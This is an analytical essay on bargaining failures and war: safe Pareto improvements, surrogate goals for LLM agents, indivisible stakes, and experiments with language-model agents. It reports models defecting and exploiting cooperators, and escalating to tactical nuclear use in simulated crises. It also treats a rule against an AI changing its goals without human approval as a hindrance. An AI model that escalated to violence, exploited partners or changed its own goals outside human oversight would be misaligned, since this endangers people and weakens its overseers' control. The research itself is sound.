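Agents that cannot be sure of avoiding a clash might at least agree beforehand to make it less destructive. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to do this without deciding who should yield. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of agents who, if talks failed, would fight a simulated war instead of a real one, like the simulated war the optimist on LessWrong suggested.

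But making failure less harmful may change how the two sides bargain. In the example above, suppose a simulated war would give each side 0.5 on average. A side that stood firm would then get at least 0.5 whatever its rival did, so neither side would have any reason to yield. A side that had expected 0.7 from a yielding rival might refuse to take part.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by improving every outcome without changing the incentives. Their example is a version of Chicken in which B can concede as well as dare or swerve. Conceding gives A 8 and B 0, which is the largest total, but B would never choose it because swerving is always better for B. A and B agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, reveal them at the same time, and then act as the table shows.

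| A writes | B writes | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |

The new game replaces each original payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. In both games, daring is the better choice only when the probability q that the other side swerves is above 5/6. In the new game, this is because 5q − 2(1 − q) exceeds 4q + 3(1 − q) only above that threshold. Both players can therefore expect the new game to go as the old one would have gone, even if they disagree about who would have won, and neither does worse in any outcome.

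This requires strong commitment powers. Before they play, both sides must bind themselves to act, draw lots and pay according to what they write. The payments must also lose nothing in transfer and have no upper limit. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assume that players never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The last assumption is reasonable for perfectly consistent agents, but a real government might take more risks if it stood to lose 2 instead of 9 in a crash.

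To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. "Tokens" in the table are messages like the pieces of paper above, which they introduced in an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Burning money means destroying some of one's own payoff.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games in which both players can gain |
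|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Tokens | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Tokens and burning money | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Tokens and payments to each other | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but mostly by allowing improvements that help one player and leave the other as well off as before. Random games are also a poor guide to real disputes, whose payoffs are far from random.

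The example with payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 has no improvement of this kind. Its peaceful outcomes already divide the whole prize, so A and B have nothing to add to them, and improving only the war outcome would change their incentives. For such games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. A and B commit never to fight. Instead, each writes "firm" or "yield", and each receives the same payoff as in the original game. If both write "firm", each keeps 0.2, and the remaining 0.6 goes to the bettor, who paid for this right in advance.

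If the bettor expects A and B to both write "firm" four ninths of the time, the right to collect 60% of the prize when they do is worth 4/9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27. A and B share the price the bettor pays for it, which raises each one's average from about 0.37 to 0.5, the same as an equal split would have given them. This works only if the bettor can't influence what they write and something forces two powerful rivals to hand over the 60%.

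### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement against threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob, a business owner, leaves some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless it leaves the local market. Bob could make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refused and Alice carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

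The savings could be large. In the earlier example of threats, $2,500 went to waste when half of A's targets refused to pay. If A had threatened surrogate goals instead, the targets would have paid just as often, and the loss would have been only the $500 that A spent on carrying out its threats.

Alice has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If the agent treats both threats alike, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so DiGiovanni suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate. If the agent cared much less about it, Alice would go back to threatening Bob.

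Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could respond to surrogate threats in the same way as ordinary ones. Instructing the models to adopt a surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which a model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten message in a fresh conversation. In other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

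The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind those of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The experiment measured whether the target gave in. It did not test whether a real Alice would trust the surrogate goal and change her threat, which may be the harder part.

### What the parties still have to settle

These methods make failure less harmful, but they do not determine who gets what. In the revised game of Chicken, a side that dares while the other swerves still gets 5 and leaves the other with 3, so each side wants to be the one that dares.

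The two players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the random games where both could gain, they preferred different improvements about 63% of the time with payments and about 39% without. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution through renegotiation. Each player's program makes its usual demand and, if the demands clash, gives a set of other outcomes the player would accept. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap.

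They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side does at least as well by being willing to accept its own worst result among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no side can do better without another doing worse. In the firm-or-yield example, that worst result is 0.3, so two firm sides would get at least 0.3 each instead of 0.2. The method cannot guarantee more, because if B were firm and had a fallback worth more than the 0.3 it gets by yielding to a firm A, it would have a reason not to yield.

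Even this modest guarantee could encourage higher demands. With a fallback of 0.3, being firm is worth 0.7 against a yielding rival and 0.3 against a firm one, while yielding is worth 0.5 against a yielding rival and 0.3 against a firm one. Being firm is now the better choice if there is any chance that the other side will yield. Before, that chance had to be above one third. Two sides that would once have yielded and received 0.5 each might now both be firm and receive 0.3 each.

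Agents may demand more because of an improvement, which DiGiovanni's agenda compares to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Agents might therefore agree to an improvement only with others who don't raise their demands because of it. To check this, an agent would need to know what its rival would have demanded without the improvement. It is an open question whether less precise knowledge would be enough.

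DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers might accidentally rule these out. Developers might, for example, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when nobody could give approval. An agent in a commitment race may also have already locked in its demand, and surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

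## Whether indivisible stakes remain a cause of war

Most of the deals discussed so far divide a prize, but a throne cannot be divided, and a government may regard a shrine as indivisible too. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war over a throne worth 1 to each, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. But A's share can only be 0 or 1, so whichever side would go without the throne prefers to fight.

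This happens only when both sides have a reasonable chance of winning, which with these costs means that A's chance is between 10% and 90%. If A would win 95% of the time, B would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from war and would rather give up the throne. If war cost each side 0.4, the range would narrow to 40% to 60%.

### Ways to divide a throne

Fearon accepts that states could rationally fight over an indivisible prize if fighting cost little, but he thinks they usually have ways to create the compromises that the prize itself doesn't allow.

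One side can take the whole stake and pay the other for it. In the example, A could take the throne and give B money or land worth between 0.4 and 0.6. European princes often bought, sold and partitioned territory, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link issues. If A cares more about the throne and B about a trade route, each can have the one it values more.

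Rivals could also take turns. The dispute over the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have ended with two kings alternating every year. If each side values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now, the side whose king went first would get about 53% of the throne's total value and the other about 47%. Both shares are inside the bargaining range. Fearon assumes nobody thought of proposing this, since alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain.

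The last method is to draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts to the families.

Fearon therefore asks why leaders do not use these methods, and he expects the answer to lie mostly in domestic politics. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could trade provinces more easily than their successors, partly because nationalism later made such trades politically damaging at home. Fearon also cites the political scientist James Morrow, who suggests that private information often stops states from linking issues. An AI adviser might find links that diplomats had missed, but it could not make voters accept the sale of a province.

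### The loser of the coin toss

Powell bases his claim that indivisibility is really a commitment problem on a comparison between war and a lottery. However complicated a conflict over an indivisible prize may be, it gives the prize to A with some probability pA and to B with some probability pB. It also destroys part of the prize's value, a fraction dA on average if A wins and dB if B wins. The two sides therefore expect

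pA × (1 − dA) and pB × (1 − dB).

If the prize is worth 1 to each side, a lottery with the same odds as war would give A and B expected payoffs of pA and pB, their chances of winning. Both sides prefer the lottery to war as long as fighting destroys anything, so a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided.

In the throne example, a fair coin toss is worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.4 for war. But if B loses the toss, it holds nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting, so it fights. Both sides can foresee this, so the toss is worth only 0.4 to each, the same as going to war at once. Better reasoning would not prevent the war, because fighting is B's best choice once it has lost the toss.

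A binding promise to accept the result would help. If each side left a deposit worth more than 0.4 with a third party who would withhold it from a loser who rejected the result, the loser would accept it. Two AIs that could bind themselves by showing each other their code might not need a deposit.

Powell's argument also requires the two sides to agree about their chances in a war. If both are too optimistic, there may be no lottery that both prefer to fighting, just as there may be no such split. Better inference could remove this obstacle, but the loser of the lottery could still refuse to accept the result.

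Even if Powell is right, it still matters whether a prize can be divided, because an indivisible prize creates a need for binding promises that a divisible one would not. If A and B could split the prize equally, each would hold 0.5, which is more than the expected 0.4 from fighting. The split would need no enforcement if their relative power stayed the same.

Repetition can sometimes take the place of a binding promise, which may be why lotteries work for the Mafia. Suppose two equally strong families draw lots every year for a contract worth 1, and each values next year's contract at 90% of this year's. All the contracts together are then worth 10. If a war over all of them cost each family 1, it would be worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. The family that loses this year's draw still expects 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from future draws, so it keeps the peace. If there were a single draw for everything, the loser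 would get nothing by keeping the peace and would do better to fight.

The same logic can support an arrangement in which kings take turns ruling, or one in which yearly payments stop if the recipient attacks. The ability to commit to a lottery would therefore remove indivisibility as a cause of war, but better reasoning alone would do so only if the parties could spread the prize over time.

### When a fair offer is an insult

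Powell's lottery appeals to parties that care only about who gets the prize and what the fighting destroys. Some people also care a great deal about how they settle the dispute. Suppose each side would be ashamed to gamble for a shrine, and the shame is as bad as losing 0.15 of the prize. The coin toss is then worth 0.35 to each side, less than the 0.4 it expects from war, so both prefer war even if they can bind themselves perfectly. Any shame above 0.1 has this effect, because without shame the toss is worth only 0.1 more than war.

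Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, found that offers of payment can provoke this kind of reaction. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals that each required a painful concession. Some participants saw only the basic deal, while others saw it with an added material benefit or a symbolic concession by the other side. In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, and the added benefit was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years.

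The researchers separated people who merely opposed a concession from those who would refuse it however much their people stood to gain. About 46% of the settlers fell into the second group on giving up land. Added benefits made the first group less hostile to the deals, as bargaining theory would predict, but increased the second group's anger and support for violent opposition. In some of the deals, the added benefit was a life free of violence, which is supposed to make a settlement attractive.

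A large payment may offend people more than a small one. Atran and Axelrod (2008) report in *Reframing Sacred Values* that families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers found compensation for a bomber's family less acceptable as the amount rose from 10,000 dinars to 100,000 and then to 1 million. A large payment would have suggested that the bomber had acted for money. The Lakota Sioux have similarly refused hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills because they regard their claim to the land as a claim to their identity as a people.

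A rational model can account for such refusals by counting the insult as a loss, as in the shrine example. Atran and Axelrod object that this explains any refusal after the fact and predicts nothing. The objection is reasonable, but whichever description is right, the refusal does not come from a failure to calculate. An AI negotiating for people with sacred values would have to work within those values, however intelligent it was.

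It might still find a deal, because symbolic concessions made the strictest participants less hostile in the experiments by Ginges and colleagues. When Palestinians also gave up something sacred to them, the odds that a settler in this group would strongly support violence fell by about three-quarters. Participants did not become more confident that the deals would work, so the concessions seem to have helped by showing respect rather than by making promises more credible. But the experiments measured attitudes to imaginary deals, and they tested payments, not lotteries, so they don't show whether people would resent a lottery more or less than a payment.

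### Whether holy places can be shared

Political scientists disagree about how fixed these attitudes are. Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) attributes indivisibility to the way negotiators justify their claims. They choose justifications to strengthen their position, but some of these lock them into demands they cannot later soften. Such demands resemble the incompatible commitments that AI agents make when they bind themselves too early. Monica Toft replies to such arguments that it makes little practical difference whether an indivisible stake is natural or man-made, since man-made beliefs can be just as hard to change.

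In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, Sosis argues that land is easier to divide than a temple or a relic. People's idea of their sacred land is often abstract and may not match any particular border, so they can give up some of the land without giving up the idea. From 1972 onwards, Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over governance of Gaza in 1993 and removed its settlements there in 2005. Sosis accepts that sacred buildings and objects are generally indivisible, so the hardest cases are places like the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, known to Muslims as the Haram al-Sharif.

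Even there, the parties may be able to separate ownership from use. Segal (2005), in *The Sovereignty Belongs to God Option for the Temple Mount/Haram al-Sharif*, starts from evidence that neither Israeli nor Palestinian leaders could accept the other side's exclusive sovereignty over the site. Segal's option assigns sovereignty to God, so neither side has to accept the other's. According to leaks from the Camp David summit in 2000, one proposal would have assigned sovereignty to God and divided management of the site between the two sides. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, examines compromises that reduced conflict over holy places in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

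Surveys also suggest that access is easier to share than sovereignty. Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians in 2022 to rank possible peace deals. Each deal changed or kept the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, which made 256 combinations. They estimated that 55 of these were better than the status quo for both peoples on average. Palestinians valued unrestricted access to holy sites, and Israelis did not see it as a loss.

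These averages may not reflect people who would reject any trade, because the method assumes that everyone is willing to weigh one issue against another. The survey also predates the October 2023 Hamas attack and the war in Gaza. Israelis who had suffered violence in the conflict, or knew someone who had, found less than a third as many deals acceptable as other Israelis did. If violence itself causes this reluctance, fighting over a stake can make it harder to divide.

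### Prizes that confer power

Some prizes, like the islands that Finland refused to give Stalin in 1939, seem indivisible only because any concession would shift power. This shift in power changes which arrangements can last without binding promises. In the table, A and B again value the prize at 1 and lose 0.1 each by fighting. In the middle column, each side has an even chance of winning a war, whoever holds the prize. In the last column, the holder has a 95% chance of winning.

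| Arrangement | Chances stay even | Holder would almost certainly win |
|---|---|---|
| A single coin toss | The loser fights | The loser accepts, once the winner has the prize |
| One payment in advance | The recipient keeps the money and fights | The recipient accepts, once the payer has the prize |
| Yearly payments | Both sides keep to the deal | The holder stops paying |
| Taking turns | Both sides keep to the deal | The holder refuses to step down |

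When the prize brings power, the loser of a coin toss no longer wants to fight once the winner has taken possession, since it would expect 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 from a war. But if the transfer takes a year, the loser can attack during that year, while its chances are still even. Payment in advance also depends on an immediate transfer, and the buyer may be unable to afford it if most of the money would come from the prize itself.

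Powell doubts that many natural barriers would change the odds of victory enough to make war certain. Superintelligence might change them that much if it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Two governments could draw lots for the right to build it, and each might prefer an even chance of winning the draw to a war. But the loser would then have to let its rival build a machine that could make every other promise worthless, and it could still attack before the machine was ready.

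## What experiments with people and AI agents show

A government close to war usually faces secrets, shifts in power and domestic pressure all at once, so historians can rarely tell which of them mattered. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. Experiments can also test the four capacities of inference, information, disclosure and commitment separately, though most so far have changed only one or two.

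### Shifting power in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, had people bargain with and without a commitment problem, and with and without private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. The experiments did not vary reasoning or disclosure.

The result for commitment fits Fearon's model of preventive war, and Quek found the same mechanism in Japan's decisions just before the Pacific War. The result for private information applies more narrowly, because secrets can cause fewer additional fights if a shift in power already leads many pairs to fight. Secrets might matter more when power is stable. People in a laboratory also risk far less than governments do.

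### Whether more reasoning brings cooperation

Several studies compare language models that reason at length before answering with models that answer directly. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each player keeps some points or contributes them to a pool, which is doubled and divided equally among all four. A contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so each player does best by keeping everything, although all four do better if everyone contributes than if no one does.

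OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut cooperation by about 58%. Both tests used the same model and changed only its reasoning. Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each pair from the same developer. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

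| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma, direct | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. Game theory would predict this for selfish players. They meet once and cannot make binding commitments, so a player that thinks harder is more likely to notice that it gains by defecting.

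o1's choices are harder to defend in the repeated version, where cooperation can be an equilibrium because players may meet again. Groups of four played ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting its contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned in total. The o1 groups therefore gave up gains that better strategists might have secured.

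Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added a way to punish free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round they could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. On average, models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

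This comparison mixes reasoning with other differences between the models. One model, o3-mini, ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens per round to 37.0, partly because of punishment. It ran only once at the highest setting, so both trends are uncertain. Still, the study does not show that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

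The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely closed because newer models cooperate less. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. All the recent models defected almost every time, whether they reasoned or not. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

### What agents gain from commitments

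Tewolde and colleagues also varied the rules. Under repetition, the same players were likely to meet again. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see each new partner's record. Under mediation, a player could hand its decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also done so. Under contracts, players could agree to binding payments that depended on what each of them did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

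Mediation and contracts both allow conditional commitment. One of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, played both with and without reasoning, so the study varied reasoning as well as commitment. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if others pay it under a contract. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

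| Rules | Average of six models | Gemini without reasoning | Gemini with reasoning | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The rules mattered far more than whether Gemini reasoned. When agents were selected for selfish success, cooperation became rarer without commitments but almost universal with them. General competence also seems to have mattered. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model under the original rules, scored only 0.24 with mediation and 0.45 with contracts. Weaker models may gain less from commitments because an agent has to understand a commitment to benefit from it.

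These models were trained on a great deal of writing about cooperation. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instead trained simple agents by trial and error in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other's proposal, and accepts or rejects the pair. If both accept, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each chooses its action freely.

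In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, and to defect whenever they had no deal. Agents that learned independently and could not commit to deals ended up defecting. The two groups therefore differed in their learning methods as well as in their ability to commit.

Longer commitments helped in a game where no one-round deal could benefit both agents. In each round, either one agent gained 2 and the other lost 1, or both got 0. Agents that could bind themselves for several rounds learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round. Without a binding agreement, the agent whose turn it was to lose would have done better to refuse.

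Agents that could make contracts did not always cooperate. Zhu and colleagues tested another method, in which agents learned to offer each other binding payments, but those agents still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they never found a contract both would accept. The successful method had advantages that rivals may lack. Enforcement was perfect and free, and some versions penalised agents during training for proposals that would leave anyone worse off.

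### Bargaining with secrets

In the social dilemmas above, no player has private information about payoffs. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models negotiate supply contracts in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational players, and the delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how costly waiting was.

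More capable models negotiated better deals. Before accounting for delay, the strongest group captured 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The strongest models took slightly more rounds than the weakest. The study varied general capability, which includes reasoning but also many other abilities.

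The high rate of agreement is weak evidence about war, because a government that rejects a settlement may win everything by fighting, whereas a company that refuses a contract cannot seize the goods. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that even in trade, the strongest agents still leave some gains unrealised. It draws on Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to explain this, though bad bargaining could also account for some of the lost gains.

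If secrets cause deals to fail, revealing them should help. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten AI models, including some close to the best of late 2026. In one game, a buyer and seller bargained over a single good. In another, two agents exchanged several kinds of goods. In a third, three buyers and three sellers all named their prices at the same time and could not revise them.

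The experimenters decided what each agent knew. With partial information, an agent might know that a profitable deal existed but not the other side's exact value. With full information, it knew every value. The table gives some of the results. Trade and auction results are the percentage of possible gains the agents achieved. Bargaining results are scores, with 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal.

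| Game and model | Partial information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Bargaining, GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Full information helped some models and hurt others. Grok's low bargaining score need not mean that talks usually failed, because very unequal deals also score badly. For example, a deal that gave one side only about 4% of the gains would score 0.17.

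In the auctions, buyers and sellers sometimes failed to trade when both could have gained. Suppose a seller would take anything above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $80. If neither knows the other's limit, the seller might ask for $50 and the buyer might offer $70, and they trade. If both know, the seller might hold out for $75 while the buyer offers $45, and they don't trade. Each uses its knowledge of the other's limit to demand most of the gain, like two people who each demand $60 out of $100.

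Erdogan and colleagues varied the agents' information but did not test disclosure, since the agents did not have to find a way to prove anything. The results don't contradict the theory that private information can cause war. They also fit Clifton's warning that agents with nothing hidden from each other can still make incompatible demands.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in charge of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six crises, and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose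 choice was replaced knew this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. In the games without deadlines, it was restrained, and its opponents took advantage. In the games with deadlines, it escalated sharply as defeat approached. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

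Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a war. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, first used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and finished their game on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could have many causes. A side's credibility probably matters less than what its opponent expects it to do.

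In every game about a shift in power, Payne found that models argued for acting before their chance disappeared. This resembles the reasoning behind preventive war. But the rising power had been told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so the models may simply have been following the scenario.

The study varied the scenario, the deadline and the players, but it did not vary any of the four capacities in a controlled way. The leaders could announce their intentions, but the rules gave them no way to prove those intentions or make binding commitments. Earlier simulations had similar limits. Payne cites two from 2024 in which older models also tended to escalate.

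### Why this is weak evidence about capable agents

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. In one, it was among the models that almost always reached a supply contract. In another, it defected in social dilemmas but cooperated much more when it could sign contracts. In the third, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every simulated crisis with a deadline. Any one of these results is a poor guide to how the model behaves in conflicts generally.

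War also did the language models no real harm. In the bargaining model, the range of deals both sides would accept is as wide as their combined costs of war. If language models treat those costs as fictional and try only to win, the range shrinks to nothing, and they may fight where governments would settle. Payne's game gave the players even less reason to compromise, because it had victory conditions and every match produced a winner.

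A lack of real stakes can also make a model look more peaceful than it is. When Li and Shirado let GPT-4o divide an imaginary sum of money between itself and another player who had no say, it gave away exactly half in 99% of trials.

The models in the crises talked about credibility and escalation much as Schelling did, but they had probably learned to do so from Schelling and his readers, so their agreement with the theory is not independent support for it. Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons may also come from Cold War texts that treated such weapons as usable. An AI that learned mainly from the results of its own decisions, rather than from human writing, might act quite differently.

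Models can also easily recognise familiar games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it appears often in training data. Li and Shirado avoided telling models that they were in a repeated game, because the training data might have included the claim that cooperation is the best strategy in such games.

### An experiment that would separate the capacities

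A better experiment would give the same agents two kinds of dispute, one caused by secrets and one by a shift in power. It would set reasoning, disclosure and commitment independently to low or high, making eight conditions for each kind of dispute.

An experiment on the dispute about secrets could use the earlier example, in which each side is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. In the disclosure condition, an agent could ask the experimenter to certify its strength to its rival, while in the other condition the agents could only talk to each other.

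The other dispute would involve no secrets. Two agents would divide $100 in each of two rounds, with agent A making the offers. If they fought in the first round, A would have a 30% chance of winning the full $200. If they waited until the second round to fight, A would have a 70% chance of winning the remaining $100. Fighting would cost each agent $20.

B would expect 0.7 × $200 − $20 = $120 from fighting at once. If it waited, A would leave it only 0.3 × $100 − $20 = $10 in the second round. Even if A gave B the whole first $100, B would get just $110 from peace, so it should attack. If A could commit to giving B $70 in each round, B would get $140 and A would get $60, more than the 0.3 × $200 − $20 = $40 that A expects from war.

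The table shows the lowest rate of war that the theory allows if both agents are rational and care only about their own earnings.

| Dispute | Neither disclosure nor commitment | Disclosure only | Commitment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret strength | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Shifting power | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If agents fight more often than these limits, more reasoning should bring them closer to the limits but not below them. In the dispute over shifting power, more reasoning might cause more wars, because a careless B may not foresee the second round, which gives it a reason to fight. If strong reasoners fought less often than the limits, the experimenters would have to find out why. For example, the agents might be unselfish, or a weak agent might admit its weakness because it was trained to be honest.

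The experimenters could vary reasoning alone by giving one model different amounts of time to think, as Tewolde and colleagues did with Gemini. They could describe the disputes without words like "war" and change the numbers often, so that models could not rely on remembered examples. They could also train some agents on their earnings, as Zhu and colleagues did, so that those agents learned to avoid the losses from fighting. With 400 games in each condition, a rise in the rate of war from 25% to 35% would be about three times the standard error, and so unlikely to arise by chance.

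People could play the same games for money. Researchers could not adjust people's reasoning as easily as they can an AI agent's, but people would have something real to lose, and their results would show whether only AI agents behave this way.
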